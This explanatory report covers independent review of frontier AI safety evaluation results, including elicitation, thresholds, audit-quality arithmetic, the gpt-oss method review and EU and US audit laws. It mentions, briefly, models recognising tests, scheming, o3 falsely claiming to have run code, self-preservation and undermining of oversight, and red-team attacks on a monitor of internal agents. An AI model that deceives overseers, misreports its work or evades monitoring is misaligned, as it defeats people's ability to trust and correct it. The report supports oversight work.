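# Independent assurance of AI safety evaluation results: who reviews them and how often

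## What an evaluation result claims and what assurance adds

AI developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping someone build a biological weapon, and for unsafe behaviour, such as lying or taking actions nobody asked for. They publish the findings, usually in a document called a system card that accompanies a new model. Outsiders can rarely repeat the tests because they lack the developer's access, software and records. Independent assurance means that someone other than the developer checks a finding and tells the people who rely on it how much confidence it deserves.

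Investors have long relied on independent auditors to check company accounts. The practice is still new in AI. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document at the White House that included a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Evaluators who spoke to NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) said their field has no common standard for how they work with the companies or what their reports must contain.

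An evaluation result is a reported finding about what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing, together with the test that produced it. The hardest results to check come from capability evaluations, which measure the most a model can do in some domain. One good transcript of a model breaking into a test network is enough to show that it has the ability. The reassuring findings all come from failed attempts, which are weaker evidence because the model may have an ability that the testers did not manage to bring out.

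### From a test to a published claim

In a hypothetical case, a developer has promised stronger safeguards once one of its models can break into a well-defended company network with little human help. That level of ability is a capability threshold, and the developer has to find out whether its new model has reached it.

The British AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute took that name in February 2025, argues that the choice of test should start from a risk model, a worked-out path from an ability to a real harm. It lists several methods: automated question sets, tasks in which the model acts as an agent with tools, probing by human experts, and studies of how much better people do with the model than with, say, internet search. The developer in this case picks 40 "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must get into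 a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. This choice can favour the developer because, as the institute found, performance can vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area does not show how much help the model could give in another. By leaving out its model's best area, a developer can get a lower total without reporting any false numbers.

Then the testers try to bring out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. They rewrite prompts, train the model further on similar tasks, get around the safeguards that would make it refuse, and build a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Say the model solves 14 of the 40 tasks (35 per cent) with one attempt at each, and 21 (52.5 per cent) with five. Both figures are valid measurements of the same model. The AI Security Institute called it an open scientific question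 how much of a system's full ability an evaluation can elicit, and admitted that it was far from being able to claim it was near the maximum. Elicitation can also overstate ability if testers tune the harness on the tasks they later score, so the institute keeps separate sets of tasks for tuning and testing.

If a model recognises that it is being tested, its score may be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching.

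Faulty tasks can distort the score even in hacking tests, where the model either retrieves the text or does not. If eight of the 40 tasks were impossible to solve because of a defect, the 14 successes would be 44 per cent of the remaining 32. Scoring open-ended answers leaves more room for error. At the institute, a language model grades them against a rubric that experts wrote, and staff calibrate its grades against human experts' scores.

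The developer then compares 35 per cent with its threshold. It promised to act if the model could break into a defended network, but it measured the share of puzzles the model solved. If it sets the cut-off at half the puzzles, the one-attempt score is below it and the five-attempt score is above it. The AI Security Institute wanted to define in advance which results would count as over a threshold. A threshold loses most of its purpose if the developer picks the cut-off after seeing the score. Comparing the score with human performance helps to interpret it, but this requires choosing how expert the people should be, how long they get, whether they may use the internet and whether to give them a reason to try hard.

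A system card may give the public a single sentence on a result: the model solved 35 per cent of expert-level hacking tasks and remains below the threshold. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) object that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test, or enough detail to tell whether its conclusion generalises and whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding. The same sentence may later appear in a risk report, a developer's periodic written argument that the risk from its models is at a stated level. There it serves as a premise, and readers no longer see the extra attempts, the faulty tasks or the area of hacking that the test left out.

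An evaluation result can mislead even if nobody lied. Testers make many choices under deadline, and Brundage and colleagues point to pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. A developer also benefits from a low score when a model is near a safety threshold, and from a high score on a coding benchmark when it is selling the model. A reviewer does well to ask whether the developer would prefer a score that is too high or too low.

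### Evaluating, verifying, auditing

People use the terms evaluation, verification and audit loosely, but the differences affect what a reader may conclude. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. They use verification to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true. An audit, in their usage, is a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, which gives assurance that the organisation's information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards.

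In the invented case, an outside evaluator would run its own hacking tasks on the model. A verifier would check the published 35 per cent by asking for the transcripts, the harness, the number of attempts and a list of the tasks the developer dropped. An auditor would ask whether the company follows its own safety policy, including for models it uses internally and never releases. Each can succeed and still miss a problem that another would catch. For example, the verifier may confirm that the developer calculated 35 per cent correctly on a weak test, and the evaluator may measure the released model well without learning that staff use a stronger one.

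Accountants make a related distinction between attestation engagements, in which the reviewer checks a measurement that somebody else made, and direct engagements, in which the reviewer makes the measurement. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) sets out this distinction. It is the general standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial information, issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the rules that accountants in many countries follow. The standard is still in use, and IAASB (2026) has amended it, in connection with the use of outside experts, for engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026. A reviewer who checks the developer's 35 per cent is doing something like attestation. An outside group that runs its own tasks and publishes a score with a conclusion is closer to a direct engagement. Its score is another evaluation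 result that depends on the group's own choices of test, harness and scoring, and nobody has checked it either.

Some outside testing would not count as assurance. The IAASB's standard excludes work in which the reviewer carries out procedures agreed with the client and reports the facts without drawing a conclusion. A laboratory does this kind of work when it runs tests the developer selected and returns the scores. The work may be useful, but the standard requires an assurance reviewer to decide for itself what it needs to examine.

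### The parties, and how sure the reviewer is

Every assurance engagement has at least three parties, which IAASB calls the responsible party, the practitioner and the intended users. For AI, these are the developer, the reviewer, and the customers, regulators, insurers and members of the public who act on the result. The developer can be one of the users but not the only one, so a review shared only with the developer's management does not qualify as an assurance engagement. The reviewer cannot also be the developer, a user or the party that commissions the work.

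The developer may hold several roles at once, since it builds the model, measures it, and often hires the reviewer. In many attestation engagements outside AI, the responsible party also does the measuring and hires the reviewer, for instance when a company commissions a check of its own sustainability report.

A reviewer can give reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the reviewer gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion that the developer's statement is fairly stated in all material respects. For limited assurance, the reviewer does less work, accepts a higher risk, and phrases the conclusion negatively, saying that, based on the procedures performed, "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the statement is materially wrong. How much confidence a negative conclusion provides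 depends on how thorough the review was, so the IAASB expects the report to summarize the procedures. Limited assurance can range from just above inconsequential to just below reasonable assurance, and the board says that neither level can ordinarily be expressed as a number.

A developer cannot fix a vague claim by asking for the weaker level of assurance. Both levels need suitable criteria, the benchmarks against which the reviewer checks the claim, and criteria that are unsuitable for one level are unsuitable for the other. IAASB does allow a narrower engagement on the part of the subject for which suitable criteria exist, as long as the report does not present it as covering the whole.

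That allowance fits AI rather well. A reviewer with the logs could plausibly give reasonable assurance that the model solved 14 of 40 named tasks under stated conditions. The claim that the model is below the threshold concerns the upper limit of its ability, and there is much less evidence for it. The AI Security Institute judged the science too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR in 2026 that it is still very difficult to generalize results much beyond the specific settings of the test. He also thought some findings should be taken seriously, including the evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit supports.

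### Finding a breach and reporting it

A reviewer can fail by missing a problem or by keeping quiet about it. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, built a definition on this. Audit quality, in her account, is the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report the breach. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, quote the wording and criticise the theory around it; Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, name it as one of the two most cited definitions in the field. As a formula:

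audit quality = P(find the breach) × P(report it, once found)

Suppose a reviewer finds 80 per cent of breaches and reports half of those it finds. Its quality is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Of every 100 breaches, it misses 20, finds and suppresses 40, and reports 40. Perfect detection would raise the number reported to only 50, whereas reporting everything it already finds would raise it to 80. Better detection tools would therefore help little until the reviewer reports more of what it finds.

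The formula also shows that a clean report may be weak evidence. Simunic and Stein argue that users revise their estimate of the chance of a material error according to the auditor's reputation. In an invented example, a user starts with a 30 per cent suspicion that a result is materially wrong, and a reviewer who never raises false alarms reports no problem. The suspicion should fall to about 20 per cent if the reviewer's quality is 0.4 and to about 8 per cent if it is 0.8, even if the two reports have identical wording.

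A reviewer's chance of finding a breach depends on access, expertise, criteria and time. A reviewer without transcripts cannot count attempts, one who knows no biology cannot judge a biology test, and one without criteria has no basis for calling anything a breach. Too little time also limits what a reviewer can find. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release. AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators, states that 20 business days or more are often needed. The AI Security Institute allotted a few days to light automated tests and had low confidence that they would show a model's most advanced abilities.

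Payment, tenure and publication rights mainly affect how likely a reviewer is to report what it found. A reviewer that depends on the developer's fees, or has grown close to the developer's staff over many years, has reasons to soften a finding, and a developer with the contractual power to remove passages can soften it directly. The accountants' ethics code treats fees and long association as threats to independence, meaning freedom from ties and pressures that could change what a reviewer looks for or reports. In DeAngelo's account, auditors bid below cost to win a client and earn the money back in later years, so a client that threatens to leave has leverage. A large firm would risk losing its other clients if it gave way and someone found out, so she concluded that large firms are more independent. Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had demonstrated the learning curve this argument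 depends on, and that the link between a firm's size and its chance of discovering anything was vague.

The levers overlap. A reviewer afraid of losing a contract may avoid looking where the findings could be awkward for the client, and a long-serving reviewer may know better where to look.

For AI, the definition has some gaps. It leaves out false alarms, which are possible where elicitation can overstate ability. It depends on the market's judgement of the reviewer, and AI reviewers have short track records. And if a developer's own policy calls for weak tests, a reviewer could report every breach of it and still leave users badly informed. The other definition that Rajgopal and colleagues single out, from DeFond and Zhang (2014), comes closer to addressing this last gap because it equates higher audit quality with greater assurance that the financial reporting itself is of high quality.

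### The audit risk model

Auditors plan their work with a related piece of arithmetic. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for audits of US listed companies, defines its terms in PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010); the appendix to PCAOB's *AS 2315* has the multiplied form, with detection risk split in two and a caution that the model does not include every factor. In its simple version:

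audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance of a material error before any checks. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss the error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. If an auditor wants an audit risk of 5 per cent, assumes an inherent risk of 100 per cent and thinks the company's checks catch half of all errors, the auditor can tolerate a detection risk of 10 per cent. If the auditor assumes the checks catch no errors, the tolerable detection risk drops to 5 per cent.

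Nobody can yet give a defensible estimate of inherent risk or detection risk for AI capability claims. Estimating inherent risk would require a record of past results that later proved wrong, and no sizable record exists. Control risk is easier to estimate, since a reviewer with enough access could test how often a developer's internal checks catch planted errors. An auditor can assume the worst about inherent risk, but must then rely entirely on detection. The chance that a test misses an ability depends on the AI model's true maximum capability, which is itself in dispute. The audit risk model also has no separate term for an error that the auditor finds but does not report, so it covers only the first half of DeAngelo's definition.

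## Who reviews evaluation results, by choice and by law

Most people who review AI evaluation results do so at the developer's invitation. Some are the developer's own employees, and others work for nonprofits, testing companies or government institutes. In 2025, two rival developers also tried testing each other's models. A reviewer may run its own tests on the model, examine the method behind the developer's tests, or judge whether the evidence supports the argument in a risk report. Legal duties are recent and vary by jurisdiction. The European Union expects outside testing of the most capable models, with exceptions, and Illinois will require an annual outside audit from 2028.

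### Reviewers inside the company

An internal committee is often the first to check a result. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence on whether a model has reached one of the company's capability thresholds. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and train further. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the group reviewed the worst-case tests and concluded that the model did not reach the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry or in hacking. OpenAI did not publish the group's deliberations.

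Boards of directors review results less directly. OpenAI's board has had a Safety and Security Committee since 2024 that can delay a release. But directors depend on what managers show them, and would struggle to tell from a summary whether the testers had used a poor harness.

Many large companies also have internal auditors, who check whether other departments follow the company's rules and usually report to the board. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers lists a head of internal audit as one example of a person who could be responsible for assurance over risk assessments. Internal auditors could check whether testers recorded every attempt and kept copies of the tasks they dropped, since these checks require little knowledge of biology or hacking.

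Internal reviewers can see nearly everything and can stop a release, and few outsiders can do either. But internal review is not independent assurance. In the audit risk model it falls under control risk, so an outside reviewer has to decide how far to rely on it.

### Outside evaluators, nonprofit and commercial

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists three kinds of outside work. Some organisations test an early version of a model with their own methods and reach their own conclusions. Others review OpenAI's methods. In the third kind, subject-matter expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and answer a survey. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, a panel of experts wrote biological scenarios and worked through them with a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests. They then scored how much the model could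 help an expert like themselves, compared with a novice. Those scores are evidence for OpenAI's assessment, but they are not an opinion on whether the assessment is right.

METR is a nonprofit that split off from the Alignment Research Center in 2023 and is best known for measuring how long a task AI agents can complete on their own. Its *Updates* cover several kinds of evaluation work. In June and September 2026, it published summaries of its own pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In October and November, it reviewed the written argument in only two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings and one on automated research. Also in October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee reported on three weeks of attacks on the system that OpenAI uses to catch misaligned behaviour by its internal agents,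 which uncovered several new vulnerabilities.

An outside test may also cover much less than a reader might assume from knowing only that it took place. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR did not assess the model's alignment, its persuasive abilities, or the risks of misuse and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. METR had assessed general sabotage of an AI laboratory by the model for GPT-5, but left it out this time, partly because a convincing assessment might need much closer work with the developer.

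Other evaluators specialise. SecureBio built a test of virology troubleshooting that OpenAI uses. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model hides its aims or abilities from the people overseeing it. OpenAI gave several outside groups access to its models' chains of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, because scheming may be visible only there. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, builds tools for searching large numbers of transcripts. In April 2025 it reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it could not.

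Commercial firms do some of the same work. Irregular, a security company, assessed GPT-5's hacking abilities before release and published its findings after OpenAI had reviewed them. Vals AI runs benchmarks in fields such as law and finance and publishes rankings. Accenture is a global consultancy better known for advising companies on their systems than for testing models for dangerous abilities. It could staff a large audit of company processes more easily than a small nonprofit, but in December 2025 it announced partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, so if it audited either company it would be reviewing a business partner.

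In nearly all these cases the developer picks the evaluator, decides which model version to provide and agrees the scope. The evaluator produces a report or a score, and the developer often puts a short summary in the system card.

### Government institutes and rival developers

Government institutes mostly depend on the same invitations. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with developers. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2026 IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described CAISI as the federal government's "voluntary testing ground". Both institutes run their own tests, and in 2024, when CAISI had a different name, they published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. A government institute does not need the developer's fees, and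 its staff may have access to classified knowledge about weapons or hacking, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model. It can download open-weight models and test them without that cooperation, as CAISI did in 2025 with models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

A rival developer has skills and hardware that a nonprofit may lack. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's publicly available models, and both published their findings in August. Each used its own in-house tests and relaxed some of the safeguards on its own models so that the other could run its tests. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery, willingness to help with misuse, self-preservation and attempts to undermine oversight. It found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but was more worried about how readily GPT-4o and GPT-4.1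 cooperated with simulated misuse. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In its tests of hallucination, meaning confident false answers, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions, while OpenAI's models refused less often and got more wrong.

OpenAI warned against exact comparisons because it knew its own models much better than Anthropic's. Each company ran new evaluations on the other's models, and neither checked a result that the other had already published. The tests examined the models' behaviour and did not try to find their maximum ability in biology or hacking. All the models were already on sale, so a bad finding could not have delayed their release. Competitors also have a reason to find fault with each other, although a company has some reason to be fair if it expects its rival to publish at the same time.

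### The gpt-oss method review

OpenAI had a particular reason to want outside review of gpt-oss-120b. Once the weights were public, it could not recall the model or add safeguards, and an attacker could train it to stop refusing harmful requests. OpenAI therefore tried to imitate a capable attacker by training the model further to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this method malicious fine-tuning. For biology, OpenAI used tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, it used capture-the-flag challenges.

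Repeating this would take software comparable to OpenAI's own training system and a lot of computing power. OpenAI argued that few organisations outside the major developers had either, and that outside assessors would be more useful if they examined its methods and evidence instead. It recruited METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and the tests, and a one-hour question session with the paper's authors.

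METR (2025) also reported that OpenAI treated a recommendation as in scope if it would improve elicitation or add evaluations, concerned catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain. The transcripts METR received came from a maliciously fine-tuned version of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b, taking the reviewers' comments into account.

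Much of the review turned on a test called ProtocolQA. OpenAI's version has 108 questions in which someone has put a serious error into a published laboratory protocol, and the model has to work out from the failed result how to fix it. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations, and ProtocolQA was the only one where it had not. METR reasoned that this test might therefore decide whether a model counted as High. It made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent:

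- Check that the ProtocolQA scores were robust. An earlier version of the test had overstated performance. OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models.
- Train the model on biology data more like ProtocolQA. OpenAI added protocols into which o3 had deliberately inserted errors.
- Show how scores change when the model gets more computing time or attempts, in both biology and hacking. METR found such a plot for one evaluation in the published paper, whereas OpenAI's model card reports plots for both domains.
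- State how much computing power, expertise and data the imagined attacker has. OpenAI defined this in the paper.
- Report how often the model refused before and after the training, and separate refusals from real inability. OpenAI published several graphs.
- Set out and justify clear criteria for classing a model as High. OpenAI did not publish any.

METR counted the first five as implemented and the last as partly addressed. Its table shows eight of all 17 recommendations as implemented, while OpenAI told METR it had incorporated nine, possibly because it counted the partly addressed one. OpenAI reported that it received 22 recommendations from all the reviewers together and acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. These totals are hard to reconcile with METR's. If METR made 17 of the 22, the other reviewers made only five, yet six of the 12 urgent ones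 would have to be theirs. Overlapping recommendations could explain this, but the two documents don't give enough detail to tell.

The review changed the evidence. Besides the repairs to ProtocolQA, OpenAI added a similar test from unpublished material, so that the model could not have seen the answers in training. The new test had 52 protocols with three questions each. OpenAI used 36.4 per cent, the 80th-percentile score of 12 experts, as an indicative threshold, and every model scored below it. Every model also scored below the median expert's 42 per cent on ProtocolQA.

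OpenAI gave reasons for turning down three urgent recommendations. Reviewers had asked it to run all the evaluations with "best-of-N", in which the model makes several attempts and only the best counts. OpenAI replied that it had partly done such experiments elsewhere and expected little gain from full reruns. It rejected comparing refusals between open and closed models because it thought the result would be uninformative. It also declined to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds, saying the test measured something its other tests did not. That may be right, but ProtocolQA was also the test on which o3 had stayed below the experts, and keeping it as a required part of the assessment made it harder for any model to count as High.

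A method review of this kind cannot show that the final numbers are right. If OpenAI had left out a run with a high score, or made a mistake when it trained gpt-oss-120b, the reviewers would have had little chance of noticing, because they had seen another model's transcripts and then read the published paper. They could say that a better harness might raise the score but could not measure by how much. In the disagreement over best-of-N, for example, OpenAI expected a small gain, and no reviewer could measure it.

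They also could not check the conclusion that the model was below High, because they did not know the cut-off to compare its scores with. When METR raised the missing criteria again after publication, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

The scope of METR's review also excluded the model's overall capabilities and whether OpenAI should release the weights, and METR was not asked about attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. Its role was closer to giving expert advice before an experiment, and following up on whether OpenAI took it, than to giving an assurance opinion on the outcome. OpenAI described the role more strongly, saying the experts were there to "independently review and validate" its method.

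In a second assignment, SecureBio, an outside group, tested the maliciously trained model with biology benchmarks, design tasks and manual attacks. It found the model generally stronger than DeepSeek R1-0528, then the best open-weight model it had for comparison, but less reliable and less thorough than o3. Two Chinese developers released new open models soon afterwards, and OpenAI, not SecureBio, compared them with gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI used the result to argue that releasing gpt-oss-120b would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Anyone with enough computing power can now repeat the fine-tuning, which is unusual for a developer's safety test, but a bad result would come too late to stop the release.

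### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring that someone other than the developer also test a model. Its AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree that qualified independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, will test the model.

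The Code allows two exceptions. A developer can do without outside evaluators if it shows that the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also go ahead without them if it started looking early and found nobody qualified. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. A developer using this second exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The first exception is awkward because a developer may rely heavily on its own evaluation results to show that a model is similarly safe, and an outside evaluator would otherwise have tested those results.

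Signing is voluntary, and companies that have not signed, such as Meta, must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires an annual outside audit of large frontier developers instead of a second test. A developer must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later. The duty applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. The auditor must know how to audit and have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model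 safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment must not depend on the result.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's section on frontier AI frameworks, which are developers' written rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Each developer writes its own framework and sets the capability thresholds in it. An auditor could therefore find full compliance with a framework that calls for weak tests, which is the gap in DeAngelo's definition of audit quality discussed earlier.

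Another reason the audit may cover evaluation results is that the same section prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. An auditor who must report on compliance with the whole section could argue that this includes checking the published claim that a model is below a threshold. But the Act does not require the auditor to rerun any test, and it leaves open how thorough such a check would be.

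The auditor's report must describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls in detail and set out the audit's methods. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest developer the law covers, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

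Unlike Illinois, California and New York do not require independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms. Both require large developers to publish a framework, release transparency reports and report serious safety incidents, and DLA Piper (2026) found the three state laws very similar apart from the Illinois audit. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. A developer in California must explain how it uses third parties and how far they were involved in assessing a new model. It can lawfully report that they were not involved, but if its framework promises outside testing, it can face a penalty for breaking that promise.

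In September 2026 California's governor signed two bills concerning the reviewers themselves, SB 813 on standards for verification organisations and AB 1405 on a register of AI auditors. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reported that the governor also asked a group of experts to recommend in November whether the most powerful developers should have to accept embedded evaluators and whether the state should define an adequate AI audit.

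The Accord on Super Intelligence, which six company leaders signed at the White House in September 2026, goes further on paper than these state laws because it includes a pledge of outside review. It also contains commitments on internal controls and a board committee, but no court can enforce any of it. A company could hire a friendly reviewer for a narrow task and plausibly claim to have kept its word.

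Opinions differ on how much a legal duty would help. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California assembly member behind AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies may test merely to reassure the public, and that strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, replied that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess something only because the law requires it, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Both concerns apply to SB 315, which will require an outside audit but lets a developer that wants an easy one write an undemanding framework.

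### The FRONTIER Act bill

A bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is meant to address that weakness with two different reviews. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It includes an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, with the developer's published framework as the criteria. Its size test is different and covers companies that, over 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The bill would cover a start-up with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending, but SB 315 would not.

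For very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, the bill adds a review of whether the framework is good enough. A licensed independent verification organisation would carry out the review, with access to records, staff and systems. It would also examine models the company uses only internally. The organisation would choose how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months. It would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before the government saw it.

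The department would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the required level of safety, unless the verifier had already identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. In DeAngelo's terms, this makes it riskier for a reviewer to keep quiet about a breach it has found.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because it does not write detailed technical standards into law. This flexibility makes the bill's test vague. A developer would pass if its precautions ensured that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, and two competent verifiers could disagree widely about both.

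| Instrument | Who must be reviewed | By whom | How often | Against what | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Signatories with general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Qualified independent external evaluators, with two exceptions | As part of a model's risk assessment | The Code's requirements for model evaluation | Under the Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
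| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Outside auditor that the developer hires | Every year from 2028 | The Act's framework section, including the developer's own framework | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| California SB 53 | Nobody; large developers disclose their use of third parties | No required reviewer | No required review | None for a review | Up to $1 million per violation of the law's other duties |
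| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | No required reviewer | No required review | None for a review | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million, for breaches of other duties |
| White House Accord | Six signatory companies, by pledge | Outside auditor or evaluator | No binding interval | No binding criteria | None |
| FRONTIER Act bill, compliance audit | Developers above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Outside auditor that the developer hires | Every year | The developer's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues |
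| FRONTIER Act bill, adequacy review | Developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Licensed verification organisation | At least every six months | Whether expected benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | The verifier can lose its licence |

As introduced, the bill could also have ended the Illinois audit before it began, because it would stop states from placing further duties on developers to undergo outside audits, report incidents or disclose risks. On 19 November 2026 Trahan published an outline of a rewrite that would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal one does. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that she had not released the full text. SB 315 itself lets a developer comply with a federal regime instead if the state finds that regime, including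 its independent audits, at least substantially equivalent.

In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed three sponsors from each party for the bill and no steps beyond its introduction and referral to two committees. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, so its sponsors will probably have to introduce it again. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress after the November elections described in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who joins the House leadership in January, is drafting his own testing and auditing bill. He would reject federal rules that stop states from going further, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects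 For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees support in both parties for rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain with a Republican president.

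## What reviewers may see and publish

What a reviewer can see depends mostly on its contract with the developer. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually negotiate these contracts one at a time and that the public rarely learns the terms. The public learned more in October and November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced arrangements for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. The contracts cover access, which limits what a reviewer can find, and publication, which limits what everyone else learns. A developer can be generous with one and strict with the other, as Anthropic was when METR studied how fast the company's research was speeding up.

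### What each kind of access adds

A reviewer with only public access can use a released model as any customer can and read what the developer has published. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments still work this way. In the invented example of a model that solved 14 of 40 hacking tasks, such a reviewer could give the model new puzzles but might not know whether it failed them because it lacked the ability or because it refused to try.

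OpenAI has supported outside tests on early versions of its models since GPT-4. Early access gives the developer a chance to act on a finding before customers get the model, though it may not help the reviewer find more. A version of the model that does not refuse requests lets the reviewer test its abilities directly. With transcripts and logs, the reviewer can check the developer's own tests in addition to running new ones.

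Some of the most capable models never reach customers, or reach them months after staff start using them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered such models, and each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chains of thought. Developers also shared non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR assessed each company as a whole instead of a single product, so it could consider risks from a system that only employees used. It wrote a private report for each participant and then a public one, which could disclose only the non-public information that participants approved.

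Employees can tell a reviewer things that nobody chose to write down, such as which experiment went wrong or which record to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made this case to NPR, saying that employees "help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

Even a reviewer with all of this may depend on the developer to hand over complete records. A reviewer who reads the transcripts of 40 hacking tasks cannot tell that the developer ran 45 and left out five, unless they can search the company's systems themselves or an employee tells them.

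### The four AI Assurance Levels

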